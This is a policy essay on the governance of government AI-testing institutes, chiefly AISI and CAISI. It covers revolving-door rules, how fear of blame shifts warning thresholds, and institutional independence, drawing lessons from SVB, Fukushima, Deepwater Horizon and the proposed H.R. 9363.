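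Waiting periods often let former officials help their new employers behind the scenes. When Robert Khuzami, the SEC's former head of enforcement, joined a large law firm, he could not appear before the SEC for the firm's clients for a year, but he could advise his new colleagues, as POGO's *Former SEC Enforcer Joins Major Law Firm* points out. Banning all work for developers during the waiting period would prevent this, but it would cost more. If 20 of AISI's roughly 100 staff left for developers each year and the government paid each of them to wait six months, it would spend the equivalent of ten full-time salaries, or about 10% of AISI's payroll, on people who weren't working. AI skills also go out of date quickly, so a long wait might discourage good people from joining AISI.

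Kempf suggests banning moves only to companies that an analyst has recently rated, because that leaves other jobs open and preserves most of the incentive to do well. At AISI this could amount to a general ban, since the institute tests models from most of the leading developers. AISI could avoid that by assigning each tester to only two or three developers.

But such assignments make it harder to rotate testers between developers. Rotation can help because credit analysts tend to become more optimistic and less accurate the longer they cover a firm. But each new tester has to spend time learning how a developer's systems work. A reasonable compromise might be to change assignments every two years and ban a tester from joining a developer only if the tester had covered it during the past year.

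Making staff sell their shares removes a direct financial interest in the results. This is simple when the shares trade on a stock exchange, but an employee of a private company may have no buyer or may have to give up shares that have not yet vested. A government that insists on a sale may therefore lose the recruits who know most about the newest models. It could let them keep the shares and work only on other developers' models, but they would still profit from harsh reports on a rival. Selling shares also doesn't remove the hope of a future job.

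A cheaper remedy is to check the work of people who leave. The United States already requires rating agencies to do this when an analyst moves to a firm they helped rate. An institute could have a colleague review the logs from a departing tester's final year, looking for promising attacks that the tester dropped or findings that became milder between the draft and the final report. The institute would pay for a review only when somebody left, and staff would know in advance that their work would be checked.

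An institute could also publish every move its staff make to or from the companies it tests. Former SEC employees must tell the agency if they plan to represent a client before it within two years of leaving. POGO's *Dangerous Liaisons* used almost 2,000 of these notices, filed by more than 400 people between 2001 and 2010, to trace the revolving door. AISI is so much smaller that a statistical study of its leavers would take many years, but Parliament could still use a public list to see which cases to ask about.

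A public record of each evaluator's accuracy would address the problem most directly, because employers could see who was good at finding faults without relying on the tested company's opinion. An institute could score evaluators by planting faults for them to find. However, a score based on about 20 faults is too uncertain to rank individuals fairly, so a useful record would take years to build. Developers could also use the public scores to choose whom to hire. An institute might do better to publish scores for whole teams and give each evaluator a private copy of their own record, which they could show to any employer when they leave.

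## Does fear of blame make officials warn too little or too much?

Even evaluators who don't want to work for a developer have reputations to protect. A false warning can embarrass their institute and annoy a minister, while failing to warn of a real danger can end a career. Fear of blame can therefore make officials warn too little or too much, depending on which mistake would get them into more trouble.

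### When is a warning worth giving?

Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a probability p that a model is dangerous. If the evaluator warns and the model is safe, the false alarm costs F, for example because the developer delayed a useful product. If the evaluator says nothing and the model is dangerous, the miss costs M. The average costs are:

Cost of warning = (1 − p)F

Cost of silence = pM

Warning is the better choice when pM is greater than (1 − p)F, which means:

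p > F / (F + M)

If a false alarm does 1 unit of harm to society and a miss does 99, the evaluator should warn whenever the probability of danger exceeds 1%.

Officials also respond to the consequences they face themselves. A false alarm may bring an angry call from the developer the same week, whereas a miss may surface years later, when the official has moved on. If the official's own loss is 1 from a false alarm and 4 from a miss, the official waits to warn until the danger is 20% likely. At a probability of 10%, the official's silence causes society an expected loss of 9.9, compared with 0.9 for a warning.

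Officials warn too much when they take more blame for misses than for delay. Suppose a needless delay does society 1 unit of harm and a miss does 4, so the right threshold for warning is a 20% probability of danger. If a needless delay also does the official 1 unit of harm, but the scandal after a miss would do 99, the official will warn at 1%. At a probability of 10%, a warning does society 0.9 units of harm on average, compared with 0.4 for silence.

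The threshold for warning depends only on the ratio between the official's loss from a false alarm and the loss from a miss. An official who bore a hundredth of society's loss from each error would still warn at the right point, so a government doesn't need severe penalties for testers as long as the penalty for a false alarm is small compared with the penalty for a miss.

The formula also assumes that a warning prevents the harm. If developers act on only half of an institute's warnings, each one prevents half as much harm on average, and the threshold in the first example rises from 1% to about 2%.

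### Drugs that reach patients too late

The best-known complaint about excessive caution concerns the FDA. Critics in the drug-lag debate argue that the agency approves drugs too slowly because the public blames it for harmful drugs but not for delays. FEE's *A Deadly Caution* (2015) says that reporters can find and name people who died from a bad drug, while those who died waiting for a good one lie in an "invisible graveyard". The Mercatus Center also argues that fear of blame has made the FDA too cautious, but it cites the same calculation as FEE, so the two are not independent evidence.

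That calculation concerns how strict a drug trial should be. The usual standard gives a drug that does nothing a 2.5% chance of passing. A stricter standard would let through fewer useless drugs but reject more effective ones. In *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019) used American data on the burden of each disease to look for the standard that minimises the expected harm from both mistakes. In a 2015 version, Montazerhodjat and Lo calculated that the best standard for pancreatic cancer, a terminal illness with no existing therapy, would give a drug that does nothing a 27.9% chance of passing.

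Giving useless drugs a better than one in four chance of approval can be justified when patients are dying, because they have little to lose from a useless drug and a lot to gain from an effective one. A trial just large enough to approve 80% of drugs with a given benefit under the usual standard would approve about 99% of them under this looser one. For prostate cancer, which is less deadly, the researchers found that the usual standard was too lenient.

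The result for prostate cancer fits the critics' argument poorly, because fear of blame should make the FDA too strict for every disease. A standard that is too strict for one disease and too lenient for another looks more like a convention that nobody adjusted. The study shows how well the standard fits each disease, but it doesn't show why officials use it. Other pressures, such as drug-review deadlines, can also push officials towards approval.

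An AI institute should set its threshold for warning according to how much harm a delay would do. Delaying a minor chatbot update would do little harm, but delaying a model that finds and repairs security flaws could leave hospitals open to attack for longer.

### Why regulators avoid complaints

Fear of blame can also make regulators too lenient. Leaver (2009), in *Bureaucratic Minimal Squawk Behavior*, showed how this could happen even if regulators take no bribes and want to do a good job. In her model, a regulator decides whether to be tough on a company, for example by opening a review to cut an electricity company's prices. A review is right if the company's costs have fallen, but only the company knows its costs for certain. The company complains in public if the regulator is wrongly tough but keeps quiet if the regulator is wrongly generous.

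Suppose able regulators read the evidence correctly 90% of the time and weaker ones 60%, and that the two kinds are equally common. Outsiders can't tell them apart, so they judge by results. If all regulators follow the evidence, outsiders will draw these conclusions:

| What outsiders see | Chance that the regulator is able |
|---|---|
| A tough decision that was right | 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.6) = 60% |
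| A tough decision that was wrong | 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.4) = 20% |
| A generous decision, with no complaint | 50% |

A weaker regulator who is tough can expect an average rating of 0.6 × 60% + 0.4 × 20% = 44%, below the 50% for being generous. An able regulator who is tough can expect 56%. Weaker regulators who care enough about their reputation will therefore sometimes ignore evidence that they should be tough. They won't always do so, because if they did, outsiders would take any tough decision as proof of ability, and weaker regulators would start being tough to impress them.

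Leaver tested this idea on US state utility commissions, whose members serve fixed terms. Commissioners with longer terms should worry less about what their next employer thinks, so they should open more reviews when costs fall. If companies were instead bribing commissioners, longer terms should lead to fewer reviews, because corrupt relationships take time to build.

Leaver (2007), a working paper, covers 99 electricity companies in 39 states from 1982 to 1990. Extending terms from five years to six was associated with a 6.3 percentage point higher chance of a review in a given year. The increase was 12.4 points where costs had fallen most and zero where they had risen most. The longer terms were also associated with electricity prices about 0.07 cents per kilowatt-hour lower, or roughly $7 a year for a household that uses 10,000 kilowatt-hours.

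This is good evidence against the bribery explanation, but weaker evidence that fear of complaints is the cause. The records often did not say whether the commission or the company had asked for the review, although the lower prices suggest that companies seeking increases did not cause the result. Commissioners with longer terms may also know their job better, but Leaver points out that reviews dropped soon after states shortened their terms, before commissioners could have lost much experience.

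AI developers are in a similar position to the electricity companies. They know their models better than the institute does, and they have an incentive to publicise its false alarms but not its misses. A tester with a working attack can answer a developer's complaint by demonstrating the attack again. Testers face more pressure when their finding is a judgment, such as whether a chatbot's advice would help someone to make a pathogen.

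Leaver suggests giving a voice to people on the other side, such as consumers, and using public audits that report good decisions as well as mistakes. She also favours longer terms and fewer mid-career professionals who are thinking about their next job, though she does not recommend jobs for life. Her preference for longer terms conflicts with the short tours of duty that Michael Kratsios wants for CAISI.

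### The slow response to Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank, in California, failed on 10 March 2023 after customers rushed to withdraw their money. The bank had large unrealised losses on its investments, and 94% of its deposits were uninsured, according to Yeni Şafak's *Fed vice chair blames 'culture of risk aversion' for SVB collapse*. Seven weeks later, the bank's federal supervisor, the Federal Reserve, published a review of its own work, which concluded that supervisors had not fully appreciated how vulnerable the bank was and had not done enough about the weaknesses they did identify (Federal Reserve, 2023).

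Supervisors had issued Silicon Valley Bank 54 formal findings since 2019, and 31 were still open when it failed, not counting four on consumer rules. RegReport's *Bank's board, EGRRCPA, supervision lapses played key roles in failure of SVB* (2023) reported that the 31 open findings were three times the average at similar banks. Twelve of them were the more urgent kind, which require a bank's immediate attention.

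Acting on the findings took much longer, as the Federal Reserve review shows:

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| October–November 2021 | Supervisors consider rating the bank's governance "deficient" but decide they need more support for it |
| 2 November 2021 | They issue six findings on how the bank manages its liquidity, meaning its ability to pay customers who want their money |
| 31 May 2022 | They issue three urgent findings on the board, risk management and internal audit |
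| 17 August 2022 | They issue the "deficient" rating, which normally leads to an enforcement agreement |
| 1 December 2022 | They warn senior officials that clients have withdrawn a net $49 billion that year |
| 10 March 2023 | The bank fails, with the enforcement agreement still in draft |

Supervisors therefore spent about nine months on the rating and almost seven more on an agreement they never finished. The rating was delayed partly because another team had rated the bank satisfactory only a few months earlier, and officials were reluctant to overturn its decision.

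Staff told the reviewers that since 2018 they had felt pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to gather more proof before acting, though no formal policy required this. In 2021 they told the bank to expect an enforcement agreement about its computer systems, then dropped the plan because they thought policymakers would not support it. In terms of the formula, a false alarm had become worse for the staff themselves, so they waited for a higher probability of danger.

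These accounts come from interviews after the failure, when staff had reason to blame pressure from above. The Fed now also criticises its 2023 review, noting in *Independent Review of the 2023 U.S. Bank Failures* that its own staff did the work quickly and with a limited scope. According to ABA Banking Journal's *Post-mortem reports on bank failures highlight supervisory missteps, call for changes* (2023), the Fed conceded in the 2023 review that tougher requirements might not have saved the bank.

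Critics also say supervisors pressed the bank on the wrong issues. Testimony to the House Oversight Committee (2023) argued that they had focused on compliance and governance instead of the risks that destroyed the bank. Michelle Bowman, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, went further in October 2026, saying that none of the 54 findings addressed the core financial risks, according to The Ritz Herald's *Fed's Bowman Calls for Clearer Accountability in Bank Supervision After SVB Lessons*. The Fed's list of open findings only partly supports her. Six findings concerned liquidity and one the bank's models of interest rate risk, but these dealt with plans, tests and limits rather than the size of the bank's exposure. At least 13 others concerned computer systems or data.

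Fear of blame might also explain this pattern, because a supervisor can more easily prove that a plan is missing than that a profitable bank is in danger. An AI institute could make the same mistake by filling its reports with findings about gaps in a developer's paperwork.

A month earlier, Bowman had announced the first results of an outside review by the consulting firm Starling. Starling found that supervisors knew or should have known about the main weaknesses by March 2022, and that some thought it safer to do nothing unless they were certain, according to NBC Palm Springs' *Federal Reserve Review Finds Supervisors Missed Warning Signs Before SVB Collapse* (2026). It attributed the delay to a long-standing culture of risk aversion and confusion about who could decide, not to the 2018 changes or to orders from Randal Quarles, then vice chair for supervision.

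That review has its own problems. In a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), senators wrote that Starling appears to have close ties to Quarles, whose policies the 2023 review had criticised. The Fed had not released the full report when Bowman spoke. Campbell (2026), in *SVB report explores existing record, leaves new insights for later*, describes the first part as an assessment of three earlier government reviews, so its agreement with them adds little new evidence. The two Fed reviews agree that staff found it safer to wait than to act, but disagree about who made staff feel that way.

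### Two supervisors for the same bank

Silicon Valley Bank is a single case, and nobody can know how other supervisors would have handled it. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2014) compares supervisors across many banks. The comparison is possible because US law requires federal and state supervisors to take turns examining certain banks at fixed intervals, using the same rules and rating scale.

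Rotating supervisors makes it possible to compare each bank's federal ratings with its own state ratings. This avoids the bias that would arise if one group supervised riskier banks. A bank's health may change between examinations, but there is no reason for it to worsen whenever a federal examination is due. Neither the bank nor the supervisors choose the timing, so they cannot arrange for the more lenient supervisor to come when the bank is in trouble. If ratings across many banks fall more often in federal examinations, the likely cause is the supervisor.

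Federal supervisors lowered ratings almost twice as often as state supervisors, who partly reversed these downgrades by raising ratings more often. Under federal supervisors, banks also reported more bad loans and other weak assets and held more capital to absorb losses.

The design shows that state and federal supervisors had different standards, but not which standard was better. Agarwal and colleagues also found higher bank failure rates where state supervisors were more lenient. That suggests the leniency was harmful, although this correlation is weaker evidence than the rotation itself. Differences in resources and in the weight supervisors gave to local economic conditions explained part of the gap. The researchers found no support for the revolving door as a cause.

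When the state supervisors' association, CSBS (2012), commented on the researchers' draft in March 2012, two of the four worked for regional Federal Reserve banks. Those jobs are a reason to want a second study by outsiders, but the researchers could not have influenced a schedule fixed by law.

Two AI institutes could take turns leading evaluations in the same way, but they test too few models to learn much from doing so. They would learn faster by separately reading the same test logs and comparing which results they would have warned about.

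### How an institute could correct the balance

The first step is to write down the warning thresholds before anyone knows which developer they will affect. Ministers should decide how much worse a miss is than a false alarm, because that is a judgment about society's interests, and testers should estimate the probability of harm. Warnings that do less damage when wrong should have lower thresholds. If a mistaken private message to a developer does a tenth as much damage as a mistaken public warning, and either could prevent the same harm, the threshold falls from 1% to about 0.1%.

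Ministers would also have to accept that most warnings will be wrong. Suppose an institute issues 50 independent warnings, each with a 2% chance of being right. On average one will be right, and there is a 36% chance that none will be. If a false alarm does 1 unit of social harm and a missed danger does 99, the warnings still prevent an average of 99 units of harm while causing 49. A minister who judged the institute by its share of false alarms would discourage it from issuing them.

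A written threshold can still fail if people adjust their estimates to fit it. A tester who wants to avoid trouble can report a 3% risk as 0.9% to stay below the threshold. Several testers should therefore record their estimates separately before they discuss the case, and the institute should score their forecasts over time. Some thresholds can rely on a test result instead of an estimate, such as whether a model completes an entire simulated attack.

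Testers who disagree with a conclusion should be able to record a dated dissent with their reasons and their own probability estimate. The record protects them if the danger turns out to be real, and makes it riskier for a manager to ignore them. If it doubled the penalty the manager expects for a miss from 4 to 8, the manager's threshold for warning would fall from 20% to about 11%. Some testers might dissent from everything to protect themselves, but readers could eventually tell from the recorded probabilities whose dissents were worth reading.

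Automatic escalation would make a named official responsible for any decision to withhold a warning. For example, a serious finding could go to the director after five days and to a minister after ten, unless that official gave written reasons for holding it back. With a 90-day limit, the November 2021 findings on Silicon Valley Bank would have gone to senior officials by the end of January 2022, more than 13 months before the bank failed.

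Escalating the finding to senior officials might not have been enough, because staff from the Fed's headquarters took part in the decision to postpone the lower rating. Headquarters staff also graded the regional supervisors' work, which could discourage those supervisors from arguing with them. An escalated finding should therefore reach at least one person who had no part in the original decision. GAO has examined triggers that would force bank supervisors to act on unsafe practices before capital falls. Silicon Valley Bank still had a satisfactory capital rating five months before it failed, so a trigger based on capital would probably have forced action too late.

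The Fed now requires monthly reports in which examiners can raise concerns directly with senior supervisors. Whether examiners do so depends partly on what happens to those who speak up. The Senate Banking Committee's *Warren, Gallego, Colleagues Push Fed Vice Chair Bowman on Troubling Leadership* cites reports that Bowman may have pressured or removed examiners after bank executives complained about them. These are allegations, but an examiner who believes them has good reason to keep quiet.

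An institute should judge decisions by what people knew when they made them. If testers should warn whenever the chance of harm is at least 1%, a tester who warned at 5% was right and one who stayed silent at 30% was wrong, even if both models proved safe. Reviewers can reduce hindsight bias by reading only documents that existed at the time and grading the decision before they learn the outcome.

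Reviews should also cover a random sample of cases in which nothing went wrong. Investigations after failures find only the cases where officials gave no warning and harm followed, so they tend to make officials more cautious. A random sample would also include cases where officials should have warned but no harm followed, and cases where they delayed a safe model by warning without good reason.

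## How independent should an institute be, and who should check it?

Warning thresholds and recorded dissents work only while the officials who oversee an institute let its staff use them. A government that dislikes an institute's findings can replace the director, stop the reports or make its decisions without the institute. A law can protect an institute against this, but may also make it harder to correct one that does poor work.

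### What happened to CAISI in 2026

Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, became CAISI's director in April 2026. The White House removed him four days later, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. Chris Fall, an adviser in the Commerce Department, took over. In May the department deleted a section of its website about agreements for CAISI to test models from Google, Microsoft and xAI.

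On 2 June President Trump signed his executive order on testing advanced models. *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) reports that the order directed the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the government's cybersecurity agency, but not CAISI, to develop a classified way of assessing models. About a week later, officials told CAISI to stop publishing its own assessments, according to *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal article republished by Hindustan Times.

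Fall resigned in July. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reported that Commerce officials expected to name a permanent director within weeks. They had not done so by 8 November, when *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (Associated Press, 2026) described the centre's new ties to the White House.

Some of this story rests on people who would not give their names:

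| Event | Well established | From unnamed sources |
|---|---|---|
| April: Burns leaves | He lost the job within days, and Fall replaced him | Some officials blamed the administration's feud with Anthropic |
| May: the website changes | The section on company agreements disappeared | White House officials told CAISI to remove its announcement |
| June: publication stops | New assessments stopped appearing, and Congress began asking why in August | Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, and others ordered the halt |
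| July: Fall resigns | A department spokesperson confirmed it | A department official called the appointment temporary from the start |
| October–November: the White House takes more control | The White House did not answer specific questions about the centre | Three senior officials would move there, and staff had received requests to report to it informally |

The established facts show that CAISI did not control who led it and that its public work had stopped, but they don't show why. The explanation for Burns's removal is particularly weak because it rests on what some officials believed about other people's motives.

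### Would the centre gain from being closer to the president?

The administration's main argument for tighter control is security. A detailed public assessment of a model such as Mythos might show attackers what they could use it for. The June order covers models above a classified threshold of cyber capability (Mondaq, *AI*, 2026). A White House spokeswoman, Liz Huston, told the Journal that many agencies were contributing to the president's AI agenda and that Cairncross was protecting Americans while promoting innovation. In October, according to Reuters, an unnamed White House official gave a more practical reason, saying that poor coordination with the Commerce Department had shown that CAISSI's leaders needed to be closer to decision-makers.

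The security argument is a good reason to withhold some results but a weak reason to halt all public assessments. CAISI had published assessments of Chinese models that anybody can download. AISI works closely with Britain's security agencies and still published its findings on Mythos.

A stronger argument is that closeness to Trump could give the centre more influence. The Associated Press reported a view that it could bring more prominence and perhaps more money. CAISI had little influence where it was. In June, according to Transformer, it appears to have tested Anthropic's model days before export controls took the model offline, but the results seem to have made little difference. The decision came out of a struggle among presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders.

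A simple calculation shows what the government would be trading. Let d be the chance that an institute finds a danger, p the chance that its finding gets past officials unchanged, and a the chance that somebody with power then acts on it:

Chance of action = d × p × a

Suppose an independent institute finds 80% of dangers and publishes all its findings, but decision-makers act on only 40% of them. The chance that a given danger is found and acted on is 0.8 × 1 × 0.4 = 32%. If an institute inside the White House also found 80% of dangers, officials might suppress half its findings and act on 80% of the rest. The chance would then be 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.8, which is also 32%.

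The two arrangements look equal on these invented figures, but they fail in different ways. Congress and the voters can see when a president ignores a published warning, and other companies and governments can still protect themselves. If officials suppress the warning, no outsider knows it existed.

The White House also wants to keep America ahead in AI, and in October Trump created a Super Intelligence Force for that purpose under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI* quotes Clayton: "The risk of not being first is high." The force must also report on AI's risks, but an official whose main job is to keep America first has a reason to resist a finding that would delay an American model.

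### AISI is close to ministers but not to Parliament

AISI has no statute either, so British ministers could do most of what the White House did to CAISI. So far AISI seems to have gained from being close to ministers. Transformer notes that AISI's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, is also the prime minister's AI adviser, and that an interim director came from GCHQ, Britain's communications intelligence agency.

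According to the same article, AISI has almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff. The Associated Press puts the funding ratio at about eight to one. The estimates probably differ mostly because Transformer includes a $10 million loan to CAISI, spread over two years. In their reports on GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable, companies credited AISI with finding several vulnerabilities and CAISI with none. CAISI may have reported its findings in secret, so this is only weak evidence that its testing was worse.

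An institute can have influence with ministers without being answerable to Parliament. In *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, a letter dated 7 September 2026, Byrne (2026) complained to AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, about AISI's response to a meeting request. The committee had asked in July to meet AISI for its inquiry into AI, business and the future of the workforce. AISI did not confirm a meeting until the week of the letter, and the date it offered fell in a recess, when members would be away. Byrne asked for a reply by 15 September and copied the letter to the AI minister.

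The slow reply shows how much a committee depends on cooperation. AISI's staff are civil servants, who give evidence to Parliament on behalf of their ministers. Under government guidance called the Osmotherly Rules, a minister can decide which official appears. The request was also still unconfirmed at a time when Parliament might have wanted to ask about AISI's loss of access to Mythos 5.1. But the delay doesn't prove that AISI had something to hide, and the inquiry was about jobs rather than dangerous models.

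Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, rated the accountability of several AI oversight systems and gave the top rating to the US FDA's oversight of medical devices that use AI. These are one analyst's ratings, but the FDA does publish summaries of its decisions, its advisory committees debate in public, and it can recall a device. AISI has no comparable power over companies, but it could publish more and explain itself in public without new powers.

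### Japan's nuclear regulator before Fukushima

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami cut off power at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan, and three reactors melted down. The plant's regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA), belonged to the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry, which also promoted nuclear power and moved staff between regulation and promotion.

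An independent commission set up by Japan's parliament called the Fukushima nuclear accident man-made in its 2012 report. It found that the nuclear regulator, NISA, and the plant's owner, TEPCO, had known since 2006 that a tsunami reaching the level of the site could knock out all the plant's electricity. NISA also knew that TEPCO had not dealt with the danger, but never gave it specific instructions to do so.

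Other evidence suggests that NISA had taken on its parent ministry's goals. In 2011, the power company Chubu Electric revealed that NISA had asked it in 2007 to arrange favourable questions for a public meeting about nuclear fuel. A regulator with no stake in promoting nuclear power would have had little reason to do that.

Separation from the ministry would not have solved everything. In 2008 TEPCO calculated that a tsunami might reach 15.7 metres, far above the reactors' ground level. It did not give NISA that figure until 7 March 2011, four days before the disaster. A more independent regulator might have demanded the calculation sooner, but it could not have acted on a figure TEPCO had not shared.

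Japan also had a second body, the Nuclear Safety Commission, that was supposed to check NISA. It sat in the Cabinet Office, outside the ministry, but relied on the same industry for its arguments. In its 1990 guidelines, the commission wrote that plants need not prepare for a long loss of power, because operators could expect to restore it. When it reviewed this advice a few years later, it asked the power companies to help write the reasons for keeping it.

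In September 2012 Japan replaced both bodies with the Nuclear Regulation Authority. The prime minister appoints its five commissioners to five-year terms with parliament's consent. The authority comes under the environment ministry, but ministers can't direct its decisions. The new law also put limits on staff returning to jobs that promote nuclear power, and the commissioners opened their meetings to the public.

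In November 2024 the authority used its freedom to refuse a restart of the Tsuruga 2 reactor because of a possible active fault beneath it. This was the first refusal under the post-Fukushima rules. Judging by its record, NISA probably would not have refused.

The reform did not end political influence. Kunihiko Shimazaki, a seismologist who had pressed power companies hard about earthquake risks, left the authority in 2014 when his initial two-year term ended. Critics pointed out that one of the new commissioners had received money from the nuclear industry. A fixed term protects a commissioner only until it expires, when the government can appoint someone it prefers.

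Staff contacts with the economy ministry were another weak point. In December 2022 a citizens' group revealed that the authority's officials had privately discussed longer reactor lifetimes with the ministry before the commissioners considered the change. The authority confirmed seven such meetings. The following February the commissioners approved the change by four votes to one, and the dissenter, Akira Ishiwatari, said publicly that it would not improve safety. The new structure did not prevent private meetings with the ministry, but it let the public see a disagreement that NISA could have settled in private.

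### The agency that sold drilling rights

The US Minerals Management Service leased the seabed to oil companies, collected the government's share of their revenue and also enforced safety rules on their rigs. Leasing and collection brought in billions of dollars a year, while safety enforcement cost money and slowed drilling.

On 20 April 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig killed 11 workers, and oil leaked into the Gulf of Mexico for 87 days. The crew had misread a pressure test that should have warned them the well was not sealed. The Minerals Management Service, the federal agency that regulated offshore drilling, had no rule requiring that test or explaining how to interpret it. A presidential commission concluded in 2011 that the pursuit of revenue had weakened safety regulation for decades, under administrations of both parties.

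But the conflict of interest was only one cause. The service had about 55 inspectors for roughly 3,000 offshore facilities in the Gulf, and its engineers had not kept up with deepwater drilling. Moving an equally small and inexperienced staff to another department would have left most of these problems unsolved.

The Interior Department's inspector general, an internal watchdog, already oversaw the service. In 2008 the watchdog reported that staff who handled oil royalties had accepted gifts from companies and had used drugs and had sex with company employees. In May 2010 it described an inspector who examined a company's platforms four times while negotiating a job there and recorded no violations. These investigations were good at exposing misconduct but weren't designed to detect missing safety rules. Someone investigating AI testers would likewise find out that a tester had accepted a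 free holiday more easily than that nobody had tried a particular attack.

By October 2011, the Interior Department had split the Minerals Management Service into three bodies, for leasing, safety and revenue. Safety inspectors no longer worked for the people who sold the leases, but all three bodies still answered to the same secretary. The presidential commission on the Deepwater Horizon spill had recommended a safety agency with a director on a fixed term, but Congress did not create one.

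In 2016 GAO found that the safety bureau's restructuring had not fixed long-standing weaknesses in its investigations and enforcement. In 2019, under a new administration, the bureau relaxed parts of the well-control rule it had written after the spill. The split removed a conflict inside one agency but left political control and much of the old practice intact.

Neither disaster proves that a separate regulator would have prevented it. America's nuclear regulator has been separate from nuclear promotion since 1975, but its staff still let the Davis-Besse plant keep running, partly out of concern for the operator's costs. The Federal Reserve is unusually independent of ministers, and its supervisors still waited too long to act on problems at Silicon Valley Bank. Separation removes one reason for a regulator to be lenient, but a separate regulator can still lack the skill or the will to act.

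The histories also suggest caution about where CAISSI might move. Some lawmakers have discussed moving it to the departments of Energy, War or State, according to Transformer, partly because its current parent, the Commerce Department, exists to promote economic growth. Energy has supercomputers and experience with secret weapons work, and the Pentagon, now also called the Department of War, knows about military uses. But in June Trump told military and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster, so a move to the Pentagon would take the centre from a department that wants companies to sell AI to one that wants to use it.

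### Reviews by foreign regulators

Nuclear regulators can also be reviewed by their foreign peers, a check that AI institutes lack. A country can invite the International Atomic Energy Agency to assemble a team of experienced regulators from other countries to examine its own regulator. The host first assesses itself against international standards. The visitors then interview staff, watch inspections and write recommendations. A second team usually visits some years later to see what has changed.

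Such a team visited Japan in 2007, less than four years before Fukushima. It recommended clarifying the roles of NISA and the Nuclear Safety Commission. But it judged NISA "effectively independent" of the part of the ministry that promoted nuclear power, and suggested only that the law could make this clearer. Later investigators considered NISA's relationship with that part of the ministry dangerous.

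In a short review, reviewers can compare laws, procedures and staffing with a standard, but they are much less likely to discover that officials privately avoid difficult questions. They also depend on what the host shows them, and may be tactful because the host's staff could review them next. A favorable report can then do harm by reassuring a government that its regulator needs no attention.

Peer review seems to work better on problems that the host is ready to fix. A review team that visited Japan's new nuclear authority in 2016 told it to improve its inspections. Japan changed the law in 2017 and introduced a new inspection system in 2020. The European Union requires its members to invite a nuclear review at least every ten years, so the reviews are no longer entirely voluntary there.

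Ten years between reviews would be far too long for an AI institute, and there is no agreed standard to review one against. A visiting team could still choose a few completed evaluations at random, read the logs and repeat some of the attacks. This would test the work itself, which the 2007 review of NISA did not do. AISI could show allied reviewers some secret material, but the institutes already work together so closely that the team should include people from outside the group.

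### What H.R. 9363 would have changed

H.R. 9363, the AI Security and Innovation Act, would give CAISI a statute for five years. Transformer argues that a law would help to insulate the centre from political influence and make it harder for a hostile administration to abolish. The second claim is more convincing than the first. The text that the House Science Committee considered in June would have given little protection against the events of 2026:

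| What happened | What the bill provides | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| The director lost the job within days | The commerce secretary appoints the director, with no fixed term or limit on dismissal | None |
| Public assessments stopped | The director "may" publish assessments | Small, because the director could lose the job for publishing |
| Advisers sidelined the centre | The director joins White House discussions of AI policy and may write directly to the National Security Council | A seat at the table, but no power to decide |
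| Staff reportedly began reporting to the White House | The centre stays in NIST, and the secretary may study moving it | Small, because informal reporting needs no move |
| Congress was left asking why reports had stopped | The secretary reports every year to one committee in each chamber | A regular chance to ask |

The annual report would have to describe the centre's budget and the goals and metrics for judging its work. That is a useful start, but the department would choose the metrics, so it could report the number of models tested. The text does not require it to report how many assessments it withheld or how many dangers it missed.

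The bill gives the centre no power to regulate or enforce. It also bars every level of American government from using information that a company shares with the centre to regulate that company's related activities. This should encourage companies to be open with the centre, but officials could learn of a danger and be unable to use that knowledge in a rule.

The bill makes the relocation study optional, although Transformer describes the bill as calling for one. If the secretary conducts the study, Congress must receive it within 30 days. The study could recommend giving the institute new powers as well as moving it.

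The centre's funding would remain uncertain even if the bill passed. The bill authorises $20 million a year, which only permits the spending, and Congress decides each year how much to provide. The sponsor, Jay Obernolte, proposed an amendment to raise the figure to $100 million but withdrew it, admitting that nobody yet knew how much the centre needed, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

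The committee approved the bill by 29 votes to none, according to a House Science Committee record. Members amended the bill to add work on AI agents, explaining how models reach their answers, and AI that conducts AI research. None of the listed amendments dealt with the director's term or required publication.

The bill had not reached the full House by 17 September, when *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that Obernolte hoped to combine it with others for a December vote. In late November, Republicans still hoped to pass the wider package before the new Congress meets on 3 January 2027, according to Vedomosti's *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026). If they fail, the bill lapses and someone must reintroduce it.

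*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats will then control both chambers and that incoming committee chairs have promised to investigate AI companies. An opposition Congress has a stronger motive to ask why CAISSI fell silent. Its interest may fade when its own party wins the presidency, which is a good reason to put the duties in law.

### A law that protects the findings

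Britain already protects a small expert body, the Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR), with a similar law. The OBR forecasts the public finances, and its forecasts often embarrass the government that pays for it. Under a 2011 act, the chancellor needs the consent of Parliament's Treasury Committee to appoint or dismiss the OBR's chair. The act also requires the OBR to publish its forecasts, assess the accuracy of earlier ones each year, and undergo an outside review at least every five years.

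An act for AISI could copy most of the OBR's arrangements. It could let ministers set broad priorities but forbid them to alter findings, and give a parliamentary committee a say over the director. The director would then have a stronger reason to answer a committee's letters. But the OBR's legal right to the government information it needs would not transfer, because most of what AISI needs belongs to companies.

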